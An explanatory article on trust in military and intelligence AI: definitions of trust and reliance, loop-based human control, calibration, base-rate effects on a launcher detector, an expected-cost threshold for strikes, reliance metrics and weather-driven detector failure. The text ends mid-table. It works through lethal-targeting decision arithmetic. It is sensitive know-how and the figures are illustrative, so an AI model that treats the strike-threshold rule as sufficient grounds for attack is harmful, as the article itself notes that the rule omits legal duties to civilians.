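# Trust and trustworthiness of AI in military and intelligence work

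## What trust means when soldiers and analysts rely on AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental tasks that people would otherwise do, such as recognising a vehicle in an aerial photograph or translating an intercepted message. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to search sensor data, recommend decisions, steer vehicles and weapons, and read and write text. An operator is anyone who uses the output of such a system in this work, whether they fly a drone, write assessments or command a brigade. Operators can seldom check the output fully before they act on it, so they rely partly on trust. Researchers who study trust in AI try to work out when that is sensible.

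Research on trust in machines predates present-day AI. It grew out of studies of autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where people relied on machines that had failed and refused machines that could have helped. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that military studies still cite, describes a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

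### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and confidence

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed if it fails. The agent can be a human or a machine acting on the person's behalf. A person who is certain of the outcome, or whom a failure would not harm, does not need to trust the agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. An AI system is trustworthy for a given task and setting if it has the properties that would justify trusting it there. Software that identifies tanks well in desert imagery may be trustworthy for that task but not for identifying them in snow, regardless of how its users feel about it. Engineers sometimes speak of building trust into a system, and *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang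 and Chahal, 2021) found that US defence research leaned towards this approach. Strictly speaking, engineers can build only trustworthiness and the signs by which users might recognise it.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See place it at the end of a chain that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust does not always lead to reliance, because an operator who trusts an automated tool and means to use it may have no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on something they do not trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen points out that a soldier at war who has to walk on ground that may be mined cannot avoid relying on the ground but cannot trust it.

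The distinction between trusting a system and using it matters when interpreting studies of trust. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, notes that many studies measure trust as reliance on a system or compliance with it. That is a fair approximation in a laboratory where participants are free to ignore the machine, but the same measure would count obedience as trust in a headquarters where a colonel has ordered everyone to use it.

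Confidence is the most loosely used of the four words. Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann reserved "confidence" for cases in which a person never considers the alternatives, like someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon. A third usage, mentioned in *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), is more helpful for operators. It treats confidence as a judgement about one specific event and trust as broader in scope. An analyst may trust an image classifier in general but have little confidence in one of its labels because cloud covers half the frame. Many systems also show a "confidence score" beside each output, but that score is a calculation and does not necessarily reflect anyone's judgement.

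### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Why does one person trust another in the first place? The most widely used answer comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This makes trust an intention where Lee and See make it an attitude, but the more influential part of the model is its account of what the trusting person looks for:

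- Ability is the set of skills that lets the other party get results in some particular domain.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine a junior employee choosing a mentor. If the employee confides a mistake, an able and honest senior manager who feels no attachment to them might use the information to benefit the company. A kind manager who lacks ability might tell the wrong people and wreck the employee's career. The model also includes a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and matters most before someone knows anything about the other party.

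Lee and See match these three qualities with three kinds of information about a machine: performance, process and purpose. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does now and has done before. This changes little, since a person's ability and a machine's performance both hold only for particular tasks. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A machine has no principles, so integrity is reduced to a consistent method that the operator can understand. Benevolence changes most. It becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether the present use falls within what they intended. For example, a classifier that engineers designed to count vehicles may perform well by a method its users understand, but a targeting cell that uses it to judge whether a compound is free of civilians is using it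 outside its purpose.

Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. An officer who wonders whether a system is "on our side" is therefore asking about people, including the contractor and anyone who can change the software. Balis and O'Neill accept this when they write that in mature applications the trusted party will probably include the provider as well as the system.

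Trust in automation can also form in a different order from trust between people, which often begins with observed performance and ends in something like faith. Lee and See report an experiment by Muir and Moray in which the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose and started with faith. A new military system that comes with a good briefing but no record of use can prompt the same response.

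### The objection that machines cannot be trusted, only relied on

Some philosophers think that the idea of trusting a machine is confused. Annette Baier, whose 1986 work set the terms of the modern debate, distinguished trust from mere reliance by which reaction is appropriate when things go wrong. The owner of a broken alarm clock may be disappointed but has not been betrayed, because betrayal involves a failure of goodwill and a clock has none. Mayer and colleagues similarly limit their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition.

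Joanna Bryson, whom Balis and O'Neill cite, argues that nobody needs to trust AI, since people can engineer it for accountability and hold humans responsible when it fails. This is a serious point in targeting, because an officer who explains a bad strike by saying that he trusted the system may be shifting blame to something that cannot be held responsible.

Balis and O'Neill reply by adapting the word "trust" so that positive expectations of an artificial agent's behaviour are enough, whatever its intentions. This is closer to a convention than an argument, and a follower of Baier could answer that they have merely renamed reliance. Nguyen goes deeper by describing a form of trust that consists in relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at every step, whereas on firm ground they walk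 without thinking about it. People can take this unquestioning attitude to objects, as climbers do to a rope, and by doing so they make the object part of their own functioning. Its failure then feels like betrayal, as a failing memory does.

Nguyen also holds that this is not really trust in the manufacturer. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether that rope is still good after the use it has had, and even the builders of some machine-learning systems do not understand their inner workings. Nguyen means his account to describe a second form of trust, not to replace Baier's.

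Nguyen's reply seems enough to justify the word "trust". It doesn't answer Bryson's argument, though, since a rope still can't be held responsible for a fall. The state Nguyen describes might well worry a commander too, because an operator who has stopped questioning a system has usually stopped checking it. Lee and See's definition is easier to work with here. A person can hold the attitude they describe and still check the system, and researchers can ask whether the trust is calibrated, meaning that its strength matches the system's actual performance.

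### What the systems do

In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Michael Mayer (2023) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (not Roger Mayer of the 1995 model) sorts military AI into three groups. The first group analyses data. Software on a drone filters images before transmission, other programs look for patterns in satellite pictures or signals, and network monitors learn what normal traffic looks like to flag intruders. Much of this work is invisible to the people who depend on it. For example, a radio may select its own frequencies without its user thinking of it as AI.

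The second group is autonomous vehicles and weapons, including missile defences, loitering munitions that circle until they find a target, and uncrewed aircraft that fly beside a piloted one. Militaries often use them to keep people out of danger. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, a US research organisation, that a supply convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37 percent fewer of them at risk. People and software can also share a job, as in December 2020, when a pilot flew a US Air Force U-2 spy plane while an algorithm controlled its sensors and tactical navigation.

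The third group is decision support, software that analyses data or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. Commanders already use algorithms to estimate the damage a strike would do to civilians and their property, and designers have proposed tools that generate whole courses of action for a commander to choose from. The groups overlap. The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted platform for combining intelligence data and managing targets, performs some functions of the first group and some of the third.

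Michael Mayer argues that the consequences of misplaced trust are least serious in data analysis, more serious in autonomous systems, and most serious in decision support. He ranks decision support highest because a commander who follows a recommended plan is also trusting the sensor processing beneath it and the autonomous units that will carry it out.

Language models, which generate text in response to a written request, can belong to any of the three groups. An analyst can have one summarise a stack of reports or draft an assessment, and a staff officer can have one draft an order. Developers also build them into AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and can act through other software. A language model answers in prose, so a single answer may contain a dozen claims of varying quality, whereas a classifier would give one label.

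### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's control over AI systems in terms of a decision loop, the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.

With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve an action before the system takes it, as when an officer must authorise each strike that a program proposes. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts with no human intervention. Balis and O'Neill class most missile defences as human on the loop, because a crew could not approve every interception in time, and they say that cyber defence often has to leave people out of the loop.

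These labels suit individual functions better than whole machines. A drone may navigate with nobody in the loop but release a weapon only when a person approves. The labels also cover only the last step of a longer process. Before a person approves a strike, algorithms may have chosen which images that person sees. Balis and O'Neill ask whether such a decision involves any more human agency than one a machine executes alone. It probably does, since the person can still refuse and stop the strike. But the person needs a reason to refuse, and the system may have supplied all the information on the screen.

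### How military settings differ from civilian ones

Hospitals, banks and airlines also depend on imperfect software, and much of the research on trust comes from places like these. Military and intelligence work differs from theirs in several ways, though mostly in degree.

Military and intelligence AI systems face adversaries who want them to fail. Konaev and colleagues mention an algorithm that classified an image of a turtle as a gun after changes to its pixels that no human eye could notice. Spammers and fraudsters attack civilian software too, but an enemy state has more resources and more to gain. A system's good record against last year's opponent may be weak evidence of how it will perform against this year's.

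Realistic data are also scarce. Armed forces meet their adversaries only now and then, as Balis and O'Neill observe, whereas a shopping site learns from millions of customers a day. Developers have to train and test on data from exercises, simulations and past wars, so the conditions of use are likely to differ from those of training and testing, a problem known as distribution shift. Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Classification rules can keep test results and past failures from the operators who most need to know about them. The rules also limit informal talk between users, which, according to Lee and See, spreads a good deal of trust and distrust.

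Rank affects both what people do and what they report. A subordinate may follow a system's advice because a superior favours it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". He is perfectly predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him bad news. Subordinates of such a boss may not tell him that his new targeting tool makes mistakes.

Under time pressure, soldiers and analysts lose the chance to check an AI system's output. Michael Mayer expects that people who must act quickly may ignore a system's indications of uncertainty. Errors can also kill, as Balis and O'Neill concede they can with self-driving cars, though they consider the modern battlefield a harder technical problem. In missile defence, failing to fire may lead to more deaths than the occasional accident.

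### Four outcomes of advice

A system's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for a tool that labels 100 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 90 right.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (90)** | Correct acceptance: 85 | Mistaken rejection: 5 |
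| **Advice is wrong (10)** | Mistaken acceptance: 4 | Correct rejection: 6 |

Since there are only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one yields the right one. The operator and the tool together get 85 + 6 = 91 vehicles right, one more than the tool alone. Had the operator rejected ten right labels instead of five, the total would have fallen to 86, and accepting every label would have been better. On a yes-or-no question, a person improves on the machine only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. This is hard when the tool is usually right, because there are so many right answers to reject by mistake.

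The count gives every error equal weight, though errors are rarely equally serious. The four mistaken acceptances might be civilian cars marked for attack, and the five mistaken rejections might be army trucks that got away.

Averaging results across correct and incorrect advice can hide how differently people perform in the two cases. Michael Mayer describes a study in which pilots who received a computer's recommendations on de-icing did better than pilots without the aid when the advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Over-reliance, which includes automation bias, means accepting wrong advice too often, while under-reliance, which includes algorithm aversion, means rejecting correct advice too often. A single bad outcome isn't enough to show either, because an analyst who follows a source that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally accept an error and may have had no way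 to detect it. Correct advice can also reasonably look wrong. The National Academies committee points out that people may distrust an AI system because it draws on a wider range of information than they can see.

Some cases fit the table less neatly. When a surveillance tool raises no alarm, that counts as advice that nothing is there. Each claim in a language model's summary must be classified separately. Classifying a case also requires knowing the right answer. Experimenters know it because they set the problem, but an analyst who accepts a machine's assessment of a foreign government's intentions may wait years to learn which row the case belonged in.

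## When trust is calibrated, and how to measure it

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs on the task and in the conditions at hand. An operator who has just received advice doesn't know whether it is right. At best they know how often the system gets this kind of question right, and can decide how readily to follow it on that basis. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, defines calibrated trust strictly, as trust that corresponds exactly with what the system can do. Nobody's trust is that exact, and a feeling has no obvious unit to compare with an error rate. In practice, researchers ask whether trust is too high or too low, and by how much.

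### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They separately define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For example, a detector that looks for missile launchers in drone video might be right 95 percent of the time in clear daylight, 90 percent at dusk and 60 percent in fog. If the three conditions are equally common, an operator who always expects it to be right about 82 percent of the time is correct on average, but trusts it too little in daylight and at dusk and too much in fog. Trust has low resolution when, as here, large changes in capability affect it little or not at all.

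Lee and See's third property, specificity, concerns which part of the system a person trusts, and when. The launcher detector might belong to a package that also reads licence plates and estimates how many people are in a building. An operator with high functional specificity trusts each function according to its own record. One with low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole package, so accurate plate-reading makes them more inclined to trust inaccurate head counts. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's performance. Operators with high temporal specificity become warier when fog rolls in and relax when it clears, while others adjust only to long-run changes.

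Calibrated trust alone doesn't guarantee good results. The National Academies committee quotes a review in which Chiou and Lee draw this conclusion from conflicting experiments. If an analyst and a program both miss the same camouflaged vehicles, knowing when to doubt the program won't help the analyst find them. Chiou and Lee also point out that it can make sense to rely on a system that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for more important work. An analyst who counts trucks better than the software may still let it count them while she studies a more important convoy.

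### A calibrated person and a calibrated model

Engineers also use the word "calibrated" to describe the probabilities that many models attach to their outputs. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct. For example, if a calibrated detector gives each of 100 vehicles an 80 percent chance of being a launcher, about 80 of them will be launchers. This kind of calibration is a property of the model and doesn't depend on how much people trust it.

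A person's trust can therefore be calibrated even when the model is not. Suppose only 60 in every 100 vehicles that the model scores at 80 percent are launchers. An operator who has learned this and reads "80" as "60" has calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. The reverse also happens when the scores are accurate but an operator treats 80 percent as certainty.

A model can also be calibrated and useless. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a model that gives every vehicle a score of 1 percent is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell launchers from other vehicles. Calibration also holds only for the mix of cases on which it was measured. If launchers become rarer or more common, the model's scores may no longer match the share of vehicles that are launchers.

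### The same detector in two places

The effect of the mix is larger than most people expect. For example, a detector might have 95 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 95 of every 100 launchers, and 95 percent specificity in the statistical sense, meaning it correctly leaves alone 95 of every 100 other vehicles. It scans 10,000 vehicles on a highway, 100 of which are launchers, and then 10,000 in a military staging area, half of which are launchers.

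| | Highway (100 launchers) | Staging area (5,000 launchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Total flags | 590 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 16% | 95% |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 250 |
| Share of unflagged vehicles that are launchers | 0.05% | 5% |

The detector labels 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly in both places. But on the highway five in six flags are false, because 5 percent of the many ordinary vehicles is far more than 95 percent of the few launchers. An operator there should have very little trust in a flag, but can mostly rely on an unflagged vehicle being ordinary. In the staging area, an operator has good reason to believe a flag but less reason than on the highway to trust the absence of one, because one in 20 unflagged vehicles is a launcher.

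Overall accuracy does not show any of this. An operator on the highway who dismissed every flag would be right about 9,900 vehicles, 400 more than the detector, but would never find a launcher. Test results can also mislead buyers. A developer who tests on equal numbers of launchers and trucks can truthfully report that 95 percent of flags were correct, but a much smaller share will be correct on a highway, where launchers are rare.

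Odds make the calculation easier to repeat for other settings. The detector flags 95 percent of launchers and 5 percent of everything else, so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 19. On the highway, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16 percent. In the staging area, they rise from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95 percent. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged a vehicle on the highway, the probability would rise to about 78 percent, provided that the two detectors' errors were independent. Two algorithms analyzing the same inflatable decoy would probably make the same mistake, in which case the second flag would add almost no evidence.

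### How high a probability justifies acting

Whether 16 percent is enough to act on depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a flagged vehicle really is a launcher. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a strike on some other vehicle, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a launcher that the commander leaves alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. A commander who strikes faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and one who holds fire faces p × C_FN. Striking has the lower expected cost when

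p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the commander considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. A flag on the highway is correct only 16 percent of the time, far below the threshold. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, striking all 590 flagged vehicles there would cause 495 × 9 = 4,455 units, while sparing them would cause 95. A flag in the staging area is correct 95 percent of the time, which is above the threshold. Striking all 5,000 flagged vehicles there would cause 250 × 9 = 2,250 units of harm, while sparing them would cause 4,750. With this detector, a single flag reaches 90 percent only where at least about a third of the vehicles are launchers.

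Less drastic actions have lower thresholds. If failing to take a second look at a real launcher is nine times as bad as wasting a drone pass on a truck, the threshold for a second look is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. The highway flag is well above that, so it justifies a second look but not a strike.

The rule has serious gaps. It compares only two options, although a commander can often wait or send another sensor. It requires an estimate of p, which depends on how common launchers are, and in wartime that figure may be a guess. It also requires a ratio for how much worse one error is than the other, and small changes in that ratio can change the answer. At 20 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the threshold is just over 95 percent, and the flags in the staging area no longer meet it. The actual harm also varies from one vehicle to the next, since one truck may be beside a school and another in an empty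 field.

The rule also omits legal duties, so it can show that a flag is too weak to justify a strike but not that a strike is lawful. At 9 to 1 it would approve all 5,000 strikes in the staging area, including 250 on vehicles that are not launchers. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If another drone pass was feasible and would have settled the question, a 95 percent probability doesn't excuse skipping it. The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians nearby, even when the target is certainly a launcher.

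### Trust questionnaires

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it, usually by having them rate statements about the system. An influential questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, and the National Academies committee suspects this is one reason so few studies measure distrust separately. The committee sees merit in separating them. An operator may distrust a system because it performs poorly or because they suspect an enemy has hacked it. Both would produce the same low score, even though poor performance calls for a better system or a narrower task and a suspected hack calls for a security team.

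Trust ratings can miss changes in how people use an AI's advice. In an experiment reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Afterwards, everyone rated four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them. But when participants had first answered wrongly and the advice was right, those who saw the highlighting switched to the right answer 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.6 percent for those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant, and judging hotel reviews is very different from intelligence work.

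It is also hard to say whether a score of 4.4 out of 7 was too high or too low. The classifier was 86 percent accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues had picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. The same score might be too low for the classifier's general accuracy and too high for its accuracy in the study. A researcher could avoid part of the problem by asking people what percentage of answers they expect to be right and comparing that with the actual rate, but would still have to decide whether to use the general rate or the rate in the study.

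Trust scores predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Reported willingness therefore accounts for about 18 percent of the variation between people in how often they followed the advice.

Measures of a person's general tendency to trust machines are even less helpful. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of complacency about automation, which was meant to identify people who would miss the automation's failures. In one condition, high scorers caught 53.4 percent of the failures and low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, though they say the idea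 needs more research. A commander who used such a questionnaire to choose who should supervise a system might choose the wrong people.

### Agreement rates

Researchers can also measure behaviour. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. Both are easy to compute, but because they don't use the correct answers, they can't show whether trust is calibrated.

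*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same agreement rate can accompany very different levels of decision accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person follows its advice on seven of the ten, an agreement rate of 70 percent. If the person follows the seven right answers and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If they follow the three wrong answers and four of the right ones, and override the remaining three, only four decisions are correct.

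A person who agrees with a system as often as it is right does not necessarily have calibrated trust in it. Suppose a system is right 70 percent of the time, and a person who can't tell its good advice from its bad follows 70 percent of it at random. They will accept 70 percent of the right answers and reject 30 percent of the wrong ones, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58 percent correct. If they had followed the system every time, they would have been 70 percent correct. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that when a system is right 95 percent of the time, a person who overrides more than 10 percent of its answers is certain to be less accurate than the system alone, however skilled they are.

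High agreement between analysts and software can occur without any reliance, because the analysts may reach the same conclusions before looking at the software's output.

### The two reliance ratios

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having people answer twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. This gives two ratios:

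- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

The following invented example shows what the ratios add. Two analysts each label the same 100 images as showing a military or a civilian vehicle. Each analyst gets 75 right on the first attempt, and a tool gets 80 right. For each analyst, only the tool is right on 20 images and only the analyst is right on 15. The analyst and the tool agree on the other 65, correctly on 60 and incorrectly on five, and neither analyst changes those answers.

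| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the tool | 85% | 85% |
| Disagreements in which the analyst switched | 20 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 11 of 15 (73%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Final answers that are right | 87 | 75 |

Analysts A and B agree with the tool equally often and switch their answers equally often. But A's final answers score higher than both the tool's and her own first attempt, while B does no better with the tool than without it and scores lower than if he had copied it. They could easily have given the same answers to a trust questionnaire too.

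Both ratios are necessary, because anyone can get a perfect score on one of them by always switching or never switching. They can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations without them, but less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. A single combined score can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but participants rejected wrong advice no more often than before.

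Schemmer and colleagues' ratios exclude cases in which the person and the system agree at the start, because no one can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment. In the example, this removes the five images that the analyst and the tool both got wrong. The omission matters more in war than in a laboratory, because an enemy may build a decoy that fools both, and neither ratio would include the resulting errors. The ratios can also rest on very few cases. A tool that is 95 percent accurate makes about five errors in 100 images, and an analyst may be right at first on only three or four of those.

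Much military work also doesn't produce a first answer. An analyst who opens an image with the label already drawn on it never judges the image without the label. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people who have committed to a first answer may be reluctant to change it, so the two-step procedure may alter the behaviour it measures. For yes-or-no decisions, they show how to recover part of the information without that procedure. If a system is right 70 percent of the time, a person follows it 70 percent of the time and the final decisions are right 80 percent of the time, the person must have followed right advice in (70 + 70 + 80 − 100) / 2 = 60 percent of all cases. They must also have rejected wrong advice in 20 percent, followed wrong advice in 10 percent and rejected right advice in 10 percent. An auditor could do this calculation for a targeting cell by including images whose contents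 are already known.

Researchers have rarely applied these measures to people doing their own jobs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. The same ratios should work for military analysts, but the values found in studies of hotel reviews may not apply to them.

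### How trust changes after an error

All of these capture trust at a single moment, but trust changes over time. According to Michael Mayer, operators who start with high expectations of a system often over-correct when errors appear, going straight from overtrust to trusting it less than its capabilities warrant. The National Academies committee cites research in which automation failures affected trust more than successes did, and trust took time to recover. After a highly reliable system fails, people tend to split into a more trusting group and a less trusting one, and their general disposition to trust does not explain well which group they end up in.

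How much one error should lower an operator's trust depends on how many times the system has been tested or used. If it has been right 950 times out of 1,000, another error lowers its record from 95.0 to 94.9 percent, and an operator who switches it off has overreacted. If it has been used only four times and was right each time, one error lowers its record from 100 to 80 percent, and a sharp loss of trust is reasonable. New military systems are often closer to the second case.

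The kind of error also matters. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could spot, from systematic ones. If all of a system's errors are random, judging case by case doesn't help, and the most accurate policy is to always follow the system if it outperforms the person and never follow it if it doesn't. If an operator discovers a systematic error, such as the launcher detector mistaking fuel tankers for launchers, they should trust it much less on tankers and about as much as before on everything else. This applies functional specificity to an error, and over-correction often seems to be a failure to do so. If the operator suspects that someone has tampered with the software, the system's past record is weak evidence of its current reliability, so it is sensible to distrust the whole system until someone has checked it.

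Operators also see some errors more easily than others. A patrol that stops every flagged vehicle on the highway will find 495 false alarms and 95 launchers, but it will not find the five launchers that the detector missed. The patrol will rightly learn to doubt the flags, but it will not learn whether to trust the detector when a vehicle is not flagged. It may also decide that the detector has got worse since the trials, when only the traffic is different.

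Technology that seems safe, perhaps because it has gone a long time without a visible error, can lead people to take more risks. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of them serving US officers, warn of this tendency, known as behavioural adaptation. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. The economist Sam Peltzman found no fall in road deaths after new safety measures and blamed this on riskier driving, though later research found the link less simple than he had thought. A convoy commander who trusts a mine detector may likewise start using roads he once avoided. Each miss is then more likely to kill someone, even though the detector is as accurate as before. Christianson and colleagues recommend that armed forces monitor the operators as well as the software, much as they already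 evaluate aircrew throughout the year.

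## What operators need to know about a system's limits

The highway patrol could not learn from its own stops how many launchers the detector had missed. Someone has to give operators that kind of information before they start. At a minimum, they need to know what task the developers built the system for, how often it errs on each type of target in each condition, the age and source of its data, and which signs suggest that it is working beyond its limits.

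People often use a system's output to make decisions that go beyond the task the system performs. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside.

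Error rates need to be specific too. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. An analyst searching for people can't tell from that combined figure whether the algorithm found nearly all of them or only half.

For a data-fusion tool, which merges reports from several sensors or databases into one picture, the errors that matter include counting one vehicle twice and treating two as one. For a recommendation system, they include recommending plans that would fail. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes an exercise in which AI tools took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for striking a set of targets, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all the AI plans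 would have worked. A planner who doesn't know how many fail, or why, can't judge how much of the saved time to spend checking them.

### Scope, data and people

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to turn such concerns into advice for commanders. The title refers to King Croesus, whom an oracle told that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. Probasco and colleagues assume that commanders will often not know how a decision-support system works inside, so they propose questions that commanders can ask about any such system.

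They first ask how well defined the system's scope is. A program that calculates which ground a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow scope, which makes it easy to test and hard to misuse. They are more worried about language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and send commands to a vehicle, because operators will probably use such a tool for tasks nobody has tested. They also want extra scrutiny of predictions about people. Even weather forecasts, which rest on physical laws and dense measurements, are reliable only about a week ahead. Some uncertainty will remain however much data a system has, just as thousands of coin tosses don't reveal how the next one will land.

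Operators also need to know whether the training data support the system's conclusions. There may be at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from, and examples of an enemy's most valuable equipment are rare because the enemy hides it. The data may also be lopsided. If one sensor sends far more reports than the others, both people and software can give it too much weight.

Probasco and colleagues last ask how people understand and use a system's output. A system could display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second wording prompts an operator to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. Organisations, as well as individuals, affect how output is used. The researchers cite reports that Israeli forces reduced their oversight of two targeting systems after October 2023.

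The five recommendations are all about people rather than software: setting criteria for when to use a system and when to withdraw it, qualifying its operators, repeatedly recertifying the units that use it, appointing AI safety officers, and recording incidents.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't say how different a setting has to be before a commander should stop using a tool. Measurements published since then help a little, at least for image detectors. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) extends Probasco's argument about data. It recommends AI decision support for ammunition resupply and air planning, and identifies access to data as the main obstacle. Much of that data sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, so a resupply tool that doesn't receive them may miss a shortage recorded there.

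### When conditions change

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its labels match those on the training images. Any visual pattern that helps produce a match can influence the label, including patterns that have nothing to do with the target. If most launchers in the training images stood on sand and cast long shadows, the sand and shadows may contribute to the label "launcher". A launcher on snow at noon then lacks some of the patterns the classifier responds to, so the classifier may mislabel it because of this distribution shift.

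Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured how weather affects object detection in a simulated city. They trained six detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and other objects, each on 1,000 overhead images. One detector was trained only on images of clear weather, and the other five were each trained mainly on a different condition: rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. The team then tested each detector on new images of the weather it was trained on and on three sets of 1,000 images that mixed several kinds of weather. The table gives the results for the clear-weather detector. Precision is the share of its detections that were correct, recall (another name for sensitivity) is the share of real objects it found, and F1 combines the two.

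| Test images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 75% | 62% | 0.68 |
| Mixed weather, set 3 | 50% | 35% | 0.41 |
| Mixed weather, set 1 | 35% | 27% | 0.31 |
| Mixed weather, set 2 | 16% | 14% | 0.15 |

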